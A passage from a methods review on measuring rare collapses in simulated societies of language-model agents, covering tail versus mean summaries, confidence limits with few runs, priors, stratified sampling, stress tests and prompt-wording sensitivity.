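In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for summaries that stay stable with only three to ten runs per task. They argued that one or two games can dominate a mean. Two of the algorithms they studied scored more than 50 times the human level on the game *James Bond*, which raised those algorithms' averages across 55 games. A median has the opposite problem, because it would not change if an algorithm scored zero on almost half of the tasks. They recommended the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest 25% of runs and averages the rest. It was much less noisy than the median, and far fewer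 runs were needed to detect a given improvement.

Trimming also discards collapses. Society B's interquartile mean is 0.75, and it would still be 0.75 if the society collapsed in 25 of its 100 runs. Summaries designed to resist outliers are a poor choice for detecting rare collapses.

Agarwal and colleagues did not intend it to be used alone. They also recommended plotting the share of runs above each possible score, which would show that 3% of B's runs scored 0. Another of their measures, the *optimality gap*, is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target. If the target is 0.70, A's gap is 0 and B's is 0.021, so A is better. Raising the target to 1.0 makes B better, because its gap is then 0.2725 and A's is 0.30. A shortfall measure therefore shows the collapses clearly only if the target is close to the level that people need to avoid.

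Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, objected to using the interquartile mean to reduce the number of runs. They had found rare catastrophic failures of a well-known algorithm, DQN, in nearly every environment they tested. In a cliff-walking task, a few of the trained agents learned to always jump off the cliff immediately. Removing such agents from the average ignores a shortcoming of the algorithm. In another task, about 5% of DQN's runs did very badly, and a sample of ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time. Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean for combining results across many different tasks, where some are trivial and others almost impossible, and report that its designers intended it for this use.

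### The dispute over means and tail measures

The main argument for the mean is that it tracks total harm, since it weights each collapse by its probability and the welfare lost. The expected total welfare of 100 independent copies is 72.75 for society B and 70 for society A. If surviving copies can compensate the collapsed ones, or if losses are small enough to repair, there is little reason to give up the higher total.

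The mean is also less noisy, because it uses every run. If B collapsed in two of 100 runs instead of three, its mean would rise only from 0.7275 to 0.735, while its 5% tail mean would rise from 0.30 to 0.45. With four collapses, the tail mean would be 0.15. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) adds that both the quantile and the tail mean depend heavily on the shape of the tail, where there are the fewest observations.

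This noise matters less for ranking two societies than the raw figures suggest, because the gap between A and B is also much larger on the tail mean (0.40) than on the mean (0.0275). In 95% of 100-run experiments, B would collapse at least once, which is enough for its 5% tail mean to fall below A's. The mean can also look misleadingly precise. Ten runs of B without a collapse would have a mean of 0.75 and no variation, and nothing in the data would show that this mean was too high.

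One argument for tail measures is that an average can make a terrible outcome look negligible. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* about single agents that carry out multi-step tasks. If a severe failure has a small probability ε and causes harm C, and all other outcomes cause almost no harm, the expected harm is about ε × C, which can be small even when C is large. They therefore give more weight to the most harmful outcomes.

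That argument alone doesn't show that the mean is the wrong measure. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 units adds one unit to the expected loss, and someone who cares about total losses would call that the right amount. Choosing a tail measure instead requires a further reason to count severe losses more than proportionally.

Irreversibility can be such a reason. Suppose that each run represents one year in the life of a single society, and that a society stays at 0 once it has collapsed. Society A then gains 0.70 every year. Society B has a higher expected welfare in the first year, but its chance of still existing falls every year. After four years, A's total is 2.80 and B's expected total is 2.78. After 100 years, A's total is 70 and B's expected total is about 23. If society B collapses, the welfare of 97 other copies does not help the people who live in it.

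This calculation still compares means, but it favours A because the score now includes the years lost to collapse. A defender of the mean can therefore agree that irreversible losses matter, but argue that researchers should include them in the score rather than change the summary. I think this is right in principle, but such a score can be hard to construct. A simulation of a 12-month fishery or a 15-day town provides no natural value for what would have happened after the horizon, so a tail measure can be a useful safeguard when researchers cannot estimate that loss.

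The safeguard can lower average performance. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) measured this for computer scheduling, without an agent society. They had Claude Opus 5 write rules for admitting requests to a batch on graphics processors, and varied only the summary statistic used to score the rules. They compared each rule with a first-come, first-served baseline on the same streams of requests.

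| Summary used to score the rules | Average improvement | Streams that got worse | Change over the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| 95% quantile | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| Tail mean over worst 5% | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

Optimising the mean gave more than twice the average improvement of optimising the quantile or the tail mean, but it caused large losses on some streams. The quantile and the tail mean gave the same average improvement, and the tail mean did better in the worst cases. The results for the mean varied widely across five repetitions, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. In two other scheduling problems, rules optimised for the tail mean also had the better average, so the trade-off does not always occur. Karimi and colleagues rejected the single worst case as an objective because isolated outliers could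 then determine which rule ranked best.

### Why the severity scale matters

A mean hides a catastrophe only when the scale scores it as a small loss relative to ordinary gains. Society B has the higher mean because its collapses score 0. If the researcher scored each collapse as −1 instead, B's mean would be 0.6975, just below A's 0.70. The ranking changes at a collapse score of about −0.92, so the same runs can favour either society depending on how bad the researcher judges a collapse to be.

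Which society has the higher mean depends on how large the loss from a collapse is compared with the differences between ordinary runs. Multiplying every score by ten, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change the ranking. The relative size of the loss is hard to judge from WolfSociety's severity score. A score of 2 means that both the social and the market measurements reached at least twice their cutoffs, but nothing in the simulator establishes that this is twice as harmful as a score of 1. The mean and the tail mean depend on the spacing between scores, while the quantile, the worst run and the collapse rate need only their order, provided that the collapse threshold is converted to the same scale.

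A score of 0 in FRAIL's bank-run game represents the worst total payoff, 13.939 units, which is about 23% below the best possible total of 18.175. Even then, the failed bank's depositors together recover about 93% of what they put in. The score leaves out losses to anyone outside the game, such as businesses that can no longer borrow.

Including losses to outsiders can reverse a decision. Suppose a safety rule costs 0.5 units in every run and prevents a bank failure that would otherwise happen in 3% of runs. If we count only the 4.236 units lost inside the game, the rule saves an average of 0.13 units per run, which is less than it costs. If each failure also costs outsiders 20 units, the rule saves 0.73 units per run, which is more than it costs. Both decisions are correct for the losses included in the mean.

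A tail mean can also hide a catastrophe if the probability of collapse is much smaller than the share of runs being averaged. Suppose society B collapsed in only 0.1% of runs. With collapses still scored at 0, its true 5% tail mean would be 0.735, because 49 of every 50 runs in that tail would be intact. B would then look better than A on the mean, the quantile and the tail mean. B has the better 5% tail mean whenever its collapse probability is below about 0.33%. A narrower tail, such as the worst 0.1%, would reveal the problem, but a researcher would have data there only after seeing a collapse or making thousands of runs.

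For rare collapses, researchers should report the collapse probability, the number of runs used to estimate it, and the mean welfare of the surviving runs. Readers can then decide how much weight to give a collapse, which they can't do from a single average because the weighting is already built in.

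## What a small number of runs can and cannot show

The share of runs that collapse gives only a rough estimate of the collapse probability when there are few runs. GovSim and FRAIL had five runs per configuration, and WolfSociety had twelve. These are enough runs to detect a collapse that happens in most runs, but not one that happens in 1% of them.

The simplest way to estimate the probability of collapse is to run the unmodified simulation n times and count the collapses, a method called *plain Monte Carlo*. The standard calculations assume that the runs are independent and that each collapses with the same probability p.

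### When every run stays intact

If each run collapses with probability p, the chance that all n runs stay intact is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes that result unlikely. By convention, researchers rule out the values of p that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The upper limit is the value at which the chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a shortcut called the *rule of three*. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and the limit on p is about 3/n.

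| Runs, all intact | Upper 95% limit on p | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic for very small samples but works well from about 30 runs.

If none of five runs collapses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of collapse is about 45%, so the runs cannot rule out a society that collapses that often. They are not evidence of such a high rate either, because a society that never collapses would give the same result. The 95% means that, across many experiments, limits calculated this way will lie above the true probability at least 95% of the time. Calculating the probability that this particular society's collapse rate is below the limit would require a prior.

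The same arithmetic applies to claims that a result is reproducible. *SimCity* (2025), a simulation of a city's economy, tested its robustness with three sets of runs on different seeds. A pattern that failed in 30% of runs would still appear in three out of three about a third of the time.

### After a few collapses

Society B from the earlier comparison collapsed in three of 100 runs. The exact two-sided 95% interval for its collapse probability is about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true probability were at the lower end, three or more collapses would occur in only 2.5% of such sets of 100 runs, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were at the upper end.

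Society A always scores 0.70, while society B scores 0.75 when intact and 0 when it collapses. B has the higher mean only if its collapse probability is below 6.7%. This interval includes values on both sides of 6.7%, so 100 runs are not enough to tell which society has the higher mean. They are enough to conclude, at the same level of confidence, that A has the higher 5% tail mean, because that is true whenever B's collapse probability exceeds 0.33%, and the whole interval lies above that.

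Small samples are more useful when collapse is common. Fu and colleagues give a 95% Wilson interval for every combination of model, game and arrangement in FRAIL. The Wilson method is an approximation that usually gives narrower intervals than the exact method. For a bank that failed in all five runs, the interval for the failure probability is 57% to 100%. Four of the seven models had that result at baseline, so their banks are clearly fragile.

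Five runs can also reveal a very large change. With GLM-5.3 Flash as the model, the bank failed in all five baseline runs and survived in all five runs where it paid depositors to commit. If the payments had no effect, a split this extreme would occur less than 1% of the time.

### The error of plain Monte Carlo

To find the error of the estimate, count each run as 1 if it collapses and 0 if it does not. This number has variance p(1 − p), and the average over n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that variance, and dividing it by p gives the *relative error*:

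relative error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n) / p = sqrt((1 − p)/(np)).

If a society collapses with probability p in each of n independent runs, the estimate of p has a relative standard error of sqrt((1 − p)/(np)). When p is small, this is close to 1/sqrt(np), where np is the expected number of collapses. Precision for rare collapse therefore depends on the number of collapses observed, and a relative error of 10% takes about 100 of them. Reaching that precision takes 100 runs when the collapse probability is 50%, 9,900 when it is 1%, and 99,900 when it is 0.1%.

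A rough estimate takes far fewer runs than a precise one. Estimating the probability of collapse with a relative error of 50% takes about four expected collapses, or 4,000 runs if the probability is 0.1%. That is enough to suggest the order of magnitude, but not to show whether a new safety rule has reduced the risk by a third.

Comparing two societies is also expensive. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per society is approximately

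n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives about 2,300 runs per society for collapse probabilities of 1% and 2%, and about 23,500 for 0.1% and 0.2%. With only 100 runs of each society in the 1% and 2% case, the safer society would record more collapses than the other about 18% of the time, and the two would tie another 21% of the time.

### Why resampling and tail means do not help

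When no run collapses, the estimated probability of collapse is 0, and the formula for the standard error also gives 0. This wrongly implies that the estimate has no uncertainty.

The *bootstrap*, a common way to measure uncertainty, has the same problem. It builds thousands of new sets, each the same size as the original, by drawing runs at random from the original set and putting each one back before the next draw. The spread of the results across these sets indicates how uncertain the original result was. But if all twelve original runs were intact, every run in the new sets will be too. The bootstrap interval for the collapse probability is then 0% to 0%, while the exact upper limit is 22%.

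The bootstrap can still reveal weaknesses in the data when some runs collapse and others don't. In WolfSociety, Zhang and colleagues used it to estimate how quickly the collapse boundary falls as the society grows. Only 3,726 of their 10,000 resamples produced a boundary for all six society sizes, probably because the two largest societies had only just reached 50% collapse and many resamples fell below that level. The 95% interval for their scaling exponent was 0.206 to 0.277 from the complete resamples alone, and 0.152 to 0.283 with the incomplete ones included.

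A tail mean cannot make up for collapses missing from the sample. Five percent of twelve runs is 0.6 of a run, so the 5% tail mean is just the score of the worst run. There is a 54% chance that none of the twelve runs comes from the true worst 5% of outcomes. Researchers would need 200 runs to expect ten in that tail.

### Pooling different models or prompts

Combining runs from several configurations gives a larger sample, but the combined rate may not describe any of them. In FRAIL's baseline bank-run scenario, the bank failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%). If these were 35 runs of one configuration, the Wilson interval would be about 61% to 88%. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the bank survived all five runs. The interval for its failure probability is 0% to 43%, which does not overlap with the pooled interval.

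Pooling is even riskier when no run has collapsed. Suppose seven models have five intact runs each. The limit for all 35 runs is 8.2%, but it applies to the average risk across the models. One model could still collapse 45% of the time if the other six never do. Pooling across prompts has the same problem, because the wording of a scenario can change the outcome as much as the choice of model does.

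A pooled rate is still correct for someone who will use the seven models equally often and cares only about the average, but someone choosing one model needs that model's own rate.

### What a prior adds

A *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, chosen before seeing the runs. Bayes' rule then shifts weight toward the values that make the observed runs more likely. After n intact runs, it multiplies each value's weight by (1 − p)ⁿ and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

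Researchers often use a beta distribution, which has two settings, a and b. They work roughly like a earlier collapses and b earlier intact runs:

estimated collapse probability = (a + collapses) / (a + b + runs).

A uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every value of p as equally plausible. A more optimistic researcher might choose a = 1 and b = 999, which gives an average of 0.1% before any runs. The two can reach very different conclusions from the same intact runs:

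| Intact runs | Uniform prior: estimate | Uniform prior: 95% limit | Optimistic prior: estimate | Optimistic prior: 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 0.100% | 0.299% |
| 12 | 7.1% | 20.6% | 0.099% | 0.296% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 0.99% | 0.077% | 0.23% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.030% | 0.009% | 0.027% |

After twelve runs without a collapse, one researcher estimates a 7% risk of collapse and a more optimistic one estimates 0.1%. The runs barely changed the optimistic researcher's estimate, so it comes almost entirely from the prior. The two estimates become similar only after thousands of runs.

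If the reader accepts the prior, p has a 95% probability of being below each limit in this table. The 22% limit from the earlier formula can't be interpreted this way. A prior is most useful when it comes from relevant evidence, such as many earlier runs of nearly the same configuration. Results from other models may be a poor substitute. In FRAIL's baseline bank run, the other six models failed in 27 of 30 runs. A researcher who used those results as the prior for DeepSeek, with a = 27 and b = 3, would still estimate its failure probability at 77% after five intact runs. This is the pooled rate again, because the prior gives each of the other models' runs the same weight as one of DeepSeek's own. A better prior would give them less weight, but the researcher would have to decide how much less.

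When no collapse has occurred, researchers should therefore report results under more than one prior, together with the number of runs.

### The Energy Society: five seeds per setting

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) studies a group of five agents, each running on a different small language model. Generating text uses energy, and larger models use more energy per token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, and they earn more for harder questions. An agent that runs out of energy is deactivated until another agent donates some.

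The team compared agents told to maximise their own energy with agents told to maximise the group's total. It tested both objectives in a baseline and five variants, using five seeds per objective in each and a horizon of 30 rounds, for 60 runs in all. With only five runs per combination, an agent's deactivation rate can only be a multiple of 20%.

In one variant, Hansen and colleagues halved the number of available questions from 12 to 6 per round. Under a heading stating that scarcity does not cause collapse, they report that the smaller agents stayed efficient when competing, and in some cases when cooperating. At least two agents stayed active throughout every scarcity run, so the whole group never shut down. But zero shutdowns in five runs would be quite possible even if the true probability were 40%. An increase from zero shutdowns in five runs would reach the usual significance level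 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, only if at least four of the five scarcity runs shut down. The results show that the group can survive scarcity, but five runs are too few to show that scarcity leaves its risk of collapse unchanged.

A rare event can look new simply because it didn't occur in a few earlier runs. When the agents' memory was removed, the competing agent running on Gemma4-E4B was deactivated in one of five runs. Hansen and colleagues call this unprecedented because that agent had survived all five baseline runs. But if its risk of deactivation were 20% per run in both settings, it would still survive all five baseline runs about a third of the time.

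The study gives stronger evidence about events that happen many times in every run. Competing agents chose the same question an average of 12.8 times per run when they could discuss their plans and 21.0 times when they could not. For cooperating agents, the average rose from 8.6 to 21.4. The standard deviations were between 2.3 and 4.4, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

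Hansen and colleagues list statistical power as a limitation. Because they ran five seeds per setting, they advise caution about small differences and describe their results as evidence of possible dynamics, not definitive claims. They used the same five seeds in every setting so that differences in the questions would not distort the comparisons. As a result, the 60 runs are not 60 independent samples of the questions agents might face. If a rare series of questions could make the group collapse, but none of the five seeds produced one, none of the 60 runs would reveal it.

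### What plain repetition would cost

Published token counts allow a rough estimate of the cost of more runs. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated CIVA, a community of 25 agents that work in shared factories and die if they cannot cover their daily needs. The 312 full runs used about 1.26 billion input tokens and 58 million output tokens, or about 4.0 million input and 190,000 output tokens per run.

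The community ran on GPT-4o, an older model. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday human behaviour, lists the newer GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a CIVA run would cost about $1.03. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of how morality evolves, gives a cost of about $38 for one full run of 55 million tokens at GPT-5-mini prices.

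The following budget is an illustration based on those two figures:

| Goal | Total runs | At $1.03 per run | At $38 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the upper limit below 1%, if no run collapses | 299 | $310 | $11,400 |
| Tell 1% from 2%, with 80% power | 4,600 | $4,700 | $175,000 |
| Estimate 0.1% with 10% relative error | 99,900 | $103,000 | $3.8 million |

The real cost could differ a lot. A newer model might raise it by writing more than GPT-4o did. Providers charge less for input that repeats from one request to the next, and if all of CIVA's input qualified for Luna's discounted rate, a run would cost about $0.30. Longer simulations can cost more per step because the agents' prompts grow as their history accumulates. Published estimates also need checking. *SimCity* reports a cost of about $0.25 per step and $180 for a 180-step run, but 180 steps at that rate would cost only $45.

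These run counts are for one configuration, or two for the comparison. FRAIL's main experiment had 84 combinations of model, game and arrangement, so putting the upper limit below 1% for each would take at least 25,116 runs instead of the 420 it used. WolfSociety was far cheaper to repeat because nearly all of its agents follow programmed rules. Its main experiment cost about $1.62 in language-model fees.

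## Starting conditions, shocks and the probability being estimated

If none of 299 runs of one configuration collapses, researchers can put its collapse probability below 1% with 95% confidence. That bound does not cover the same society with reworded prompts, a different mix of models or a dishonest newcomer. A deployed group of agents will probably face many such variations, which can affect whether it collapses much more than the random seed does.

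### What new seeds leave fixed

Repeating one configuration with new seeds changes only the random draws, so it estimates a *conditional* collapse probability, the chance of collapse given that configuration's models, prompts, rules and starting conditions.

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much one fixed choice, the wording of the agents' personality, can matter. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Both agents ran on GPT-5.2 and had the same strategic personality, written in either a plain or a descriptive form. Over 30 seeds, the agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one. A researcher who repeated only the plain version would not have seen this difference.

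Changing the format of the personality in the prompt shifted cooperation by up to 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by at most 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The same rewrite moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75.2 points when it played a copy of itself, but by an average of only 27.1 when it played four simple programs. Testing one agent alone can therefore understate how much a prompt matters in a group, although for DeepSeek the effect was smaller between copies than against the programs.

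Simulations much larger than a two-player game show similar sensitivity. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), 625 agents on a grid cooperated at markedly different levels depending on the model, even though the incentives and connections were the same. In WolfSociety, Zhang and colleagues doubled the average number of connections per agent, which lowered the harmful fraction at which half of the runs collapsed. The drop averaged 1.7 percentage points, which is large compared with the original fractions of 3.7% and 3.0%.

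Outside events can also stay fixed without anyone noticing. Akkil and colleagues gave all five Emergence World towns the same schedule of weather and news. This made the comparison between models fairer, but it left unknown how different events over the fortnight would have affected the towns. The platform can also stage phishing attacks, sudden shortages, infrastructure failures and rogue agents, but the five-town comparison varied only the models.

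If the agents stand in for people, new seeds may also produce too little variety. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that fewer than half assessed how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did reported less variation than humans show.

### Can irreproducible runs have a stable probability?

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) argue in their review, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, that small shifts in conversation can trigger abrupt changes across a whole simulated society, so researchers cannot reliably reproduce its course with different seeds. They do not measure how often this happens.

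A collapse probability can exist even if path dependence is common. Nobody can reproduce a particular sequence of coin tosses at will, but the share of heads is stable over many tosses. Path dependence makes one run a poor guide to the next, which is a reason to make more runs and report how often each outcome occurs.

There is also evidence that many features of a society repeat from run to run. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a society of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point. The agents had personalities and memories but no assigned goals, and communicated over three simulated social platforms. The team found that 32 of 37 measures of the society met their criterion for stability. Some pairs of agents formed lasting relationships in several runs, more often than chance would explain.

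This stability held only within one configuration. Changing the model or the set of personalities often produced quite different networks, and the team found pairs recurring more often than expected by chance only in the original configuration. Stable averages also don't rule out rare disasters, which ten runs would probably miss.

### From conditional to total probability

To estimate the risk in deployment, researchers need to list the conditions that the society might face and how often each occurs. A *scenario* is one such set of conditions, for example normal trading with no harmful agents. If the scenarios don't overlap and together cover everything that can happen, then

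total collapse probability = sum over scenarios of (scenario probability × collapse probability within that scenario).

Suppose a severe scenario has a probability of 1% and leads to collapse in 90% of its runs. Ordinary conditions make up the other 99%, and 0.1% of those runs collapse. The total is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999, or about 1.0%.

The severe scenario occurs in only one run in 100 but accounts for about 90% of collapses. A researcher who simulated only ordinary conditions, even with millions of seeds, would estimate the probability of collapse at 0.1%, a tenth of its true value.

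Simulating only the average condition can underestimate the probability of collapse. In WolfSociety's simulations of 100 agents, the collapse rate rises steeply with the fraction of harmful agents. If 2% of the agents are always harmful, fewer than 10% of runs should collapse. If instead four in five societies have no harmful agents and the fifth has 10%, the average is still 2%, but nearly all of the societies with harmful agents would collapse, so the overall collapse rate would be at least 18%.

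### Dividing 200 runs between two scenarios

With plain Monte Carlo, a researcher draws a scenario at random for each run. In the example above, 200 runs would include two severe ones on average, with a 13% chance of including none. The estimate's relative error is about 70%, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from the varying number of severe runs.

*Stratified sampling* removes this part of the error. The researcher decides in advance how many runs to make in each scenario, estimates the collapse probability within each, and uses the formula for the total to combine the estimates. The severe scenario can have far more than 1% of the runs, because the formula still multiplies its collapse rate by 0.01.

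If scenario k has probability s_k, collapse probability p_k and n_k independent runs, the variance of the combined estimate is

variance = sum over k of s_k² × p_k(1 − p_k) / n_k.

For 200 runs, the relative errors of the total are:

| Design | Severe runs | Ordinary runs | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | about 2, left to chance | about 198 | 70% |
| Stratified, in proportion to scenario probability | 2 | 198 | 31% |
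| Stratified, equal groups | 100 | 100 | 31% |
| Stratified, mostly ordinary | 20 | 180 | 24% |

Although most collapses happen in the severe scenario, ordinary conditions still need most of the runs. The severe collapse rate is multiplied by only 0.01, so a fairly rough estimate of it is enough. With 20 severe runs and 180 ordinary runs, one additional collapse changes the estimated total by 0.05 percentage points if it occurs in a severe run and by 0.55 points, more than half of the true total, if it occurs in an ordinary run.

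The variance is lowest when the number of runs in each scenario is proportional to s_k × sqrt(p_k(1 − p_k)). This gives about 18 severe and 182 ordinary runs, so the 20–180 split is close to optimal.

To use this rule, researchers first have to estimate the collapse probabilities from a few pilot runs. If no pilot run under ordinary conditions collapses, the estimated p for those conditions is 0, and the rule assigns no further runs to them. It is safer to replace that estimate with an upper limit on the ordinary collapse rate, or to reserve most of the runs for ordinary conditions.

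The 24% figure also overstates how informative the experiment will usually be. There is an 84% chance that none of the 180 ordinary runs collapses. The estimate would then be about 0.9%, which is close to the truth, but the researcher could not know that because the 95% upper limit on the ordinary collapse rate would be 1.65%, enough to add as much as 1.63 percentage points to the total. Stratifying ensures that a known severe scenario is sampled, but measuring rare collapse under ordinary conditions still takes many runs.

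### The probability of the severe scenario

Even a million runs in each scenario cannot correct an error in the 1% probability assumed for the severe scenario. If that probability is actually 2%, the total probability of collapse rises from 1.0% to 1.9%. If it is 0.5%, the total falls to 0.55%. The stratified estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly two, despite its relative error of 24%.

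Evidence for the scenario probability has to come from outside the simulation, such as from logs of similar systems. Suppose each run represents one week, and the logs cover 100 weeks, one of them severe. The exact 95% interval for the scenario's probability is about 0.03% to 5.4%. Even if both conditional collapse rates were known perfectly, the total collapse probability could lie between about 0.1% and 5.0%.

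Logs may also be out of date or contain no example of the event. Any scenario left off the list has a probability of zero in the calculation. If the list omits a condition that occurs in 0.5% of runs and causes collapse in 80% of those runs, the estimated probability of collapse is about 0.4 percentage points too low.

### Stress tests or more ordinary runs?

In a *stress test*, researchers deliberately worsen conditions to see whether the society fails. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that adversarial tests and interventions are better suited to exploring rare, extreme risks than many repetitions under normal conditions. Their report, from Australia's Gradient Institute, is for organisations that control all the agents they deploy. The tests they suggest include giving agents contradictory goals, withholding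 important information, cutting off tools and inserting a malfunctioning agent.

The argument for stress testing is strong when the goal is to find failures. In the two-scenario example, a single severe run has a 90% chance of revealing a collapse, while a researcher would need 1,000 ordinary runs on average to see one. A stress test can also show developers the messages and actions that led to the failure, so they can try to fix it.

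A stress test alone shows only that a failure is possible. If a fishery collapses in 20 out of 20 runs after researchers tell one agent to take everything it can, its collapse probability under that condition is high. To estimate the total risk, researchers also need to estimate how often such an agent will appear.

Researchers can estimate how often some stressed conditions occur, such as tool outages that operators have logged for years. The frequency of deliberate attacks is harder to estimate, because attackers choose when to act and adapt to the defences. For attacks, researchers may do better to report the probability of collapse given an attack and state the frequency of attacks as an assumption.

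Searching for failures makes collapse rates even harder to interpret. If testers try 500 different attacks and three cause a collapse, 0.6% is the testers' success rate. It would be the probability of collapse only if the society faced those 500 attacks equally often.

Reid and colleagues also write that researchers need repeated runs to assess how likely a failure is in a given configuration, and they warn against treating the absence of observed failures as proof of safety. I think stress tests can discover which scenarios belong in the sum, and repeated runs can then estimate the collapse probability within each. Ordinary conditions belong in the sum too. If their collapse probability in the example were 1% instead of 0.1%, more than half of all collapses would happen under ordinary conditions, and a team that ran only stress tests would miss those collapses.

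The report also proposes multiplying the failure rate observed in simulation by a *safety factor*, which is larger for less trustworthy simulations. This can allow for differences between the simulation and reality, but the factor is a judgement. If no run has failed, the result is zero whatever the factor, so researchers could instead apply it to the upper limit on the failure rate. With 180 intact ordinary runs and a safety factor of 3, the result would be about 5%.

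### Varying the prompts

Reid and colleagues also recommend rewording the agents' prompts without changing their intended meaning, to check whether the group's behaviour changes. *Bias Cascade* (2026), a study of whether simulations reproduce known social effects, found that close paraphrases of the instruction that sets the agents' role gave substantially different results, even with nothing else changed. The model and the wording both affected whether a simulation reproduced the expected effect, but the number of agents did not.

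How to treat differences in prompt wording depends on who controls the prompts. If an operator will deploy one exact prompt, researchers should estimate the collapse probability for that prompt and test again whenever it changes. If customers will write their own prompts, the wording will vary in deployment, so the total collapse probability should account for that variation.

In the second case, the number of wordings can matter more than the number of runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the variation in single models' test answers into parts due to the question, the prompt and chance differences between runs. A similar calculation works for societies. If researchers draw wordings at random and give each the same number of runs, then

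variance of the estimate = (variance of p between wordings) / (number of wordings) + (average of p(1 − p)) / (total runs).

Suppose a tenth of all reasonable wordings lead to collapse in 10% of runs and the rest in 0.1%, for an average of 1.09%. With one randomly chosen wording and 10,000 runs, the estimate of that average has a relative error of about 270%. The researcher would usually get a precise estimate of 0.1%. With 200 wordings and one run of each, the relative error is 67%.

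One run per wording will not show which wordings make collapse more likely. When a run collapses, the researcher should repeat its wording with new seeds to find out whether the wording or the random draws were more likely responsible.

Averaging is less suitable for choices such as which model to use. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) studies language models that label and grade text. It notes that error from prompt variants and repetitions shrinks as researchers average over more of them. Differences between models or temperature settings do not shrink this way within one design, and the paper recommends reporting them beside the main estimate. The same advice makes sense for agent societies when an operator will use only one model.

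### Reporting results when scenario probabilities are unknown

If researchers have no good estimate of the scenario probabilities, they can report the collapse probability within each scenario and leave the total open. WolfSociety provides the material for such a conditional table, because Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of market manipulation with 300 and 1,000 agents:

| Manipulation | Harmful fraction at which collapse became common |
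|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump | 3.7% with 300 agents, 3.0% with 1,000 |
| Scalping (promoting an asset to a large audience) | between 0.3% and 1% |
| Spoofing (placing orders in order to cancel them) | between 10% and 15% |
| Wash trading (faking trading volume) | not reached at up to 12% |

The table shows that a single figure for "harmful agents" would hide large differences between kinds of manipulation. It does not rank them by danger, because severity is defined differently for each kind. The wash-trading result applies only to the tested range, which ended at 12%.

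Ye and colleagues suggest separating changes that are part of the research question from those that should be irrelevant. The structure of a social network may affect whether a finding holds, so it should have its own row in a table. Whether a persona is written as a list or as prose should usually not matter. If it does, they recommend describing the finding as sensitive to implementation.

When researchers know rough limits on a scenario's probability, they can report a range for the total collapse probability or plot a *sensitivity curve*, which shows how the total changes with the scenario's probability. The table below gives points on two such curves for the earlier example. In both, 90% of severe runs collapse. One curve uses the true collapse rate for ordinary runs, 0.1%, and the other uses 1.65%, the upper limit after 180 intact runs.

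| Probability of severe scenario | Total if 0.1% of ordinary runs collapse | Total if 1.65% of ordinary runs collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 0.55% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 6.1% |

An operator can use such a curve to make a decision without knowing the exact probability of the severe scenario. Suppose the operator will accept a total collapse probability of up to 2%. If 0.1% of ordinary runs collapse, the society is acceptable as long as the severe scenario occurs in fewer than about one run in 47. If the ordinary rate could be as high as 1.65%, the severe scenario must occur in fewer than about one run in 250.

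## Extrapolating from severe runs that did not collapse

When none of 200 runs collapses, the plain Monte Carlo estimate is 0, even if some runs came close. A severity score records how close each run came, with collapse beginning at 1. If 20 of the runs passed 0.5 and one or two reached 0.8, researchers can estimate how quickly runs become rarer as severity rises and extend the trend to 1. They do this with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

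### The generalised Pareto distribution

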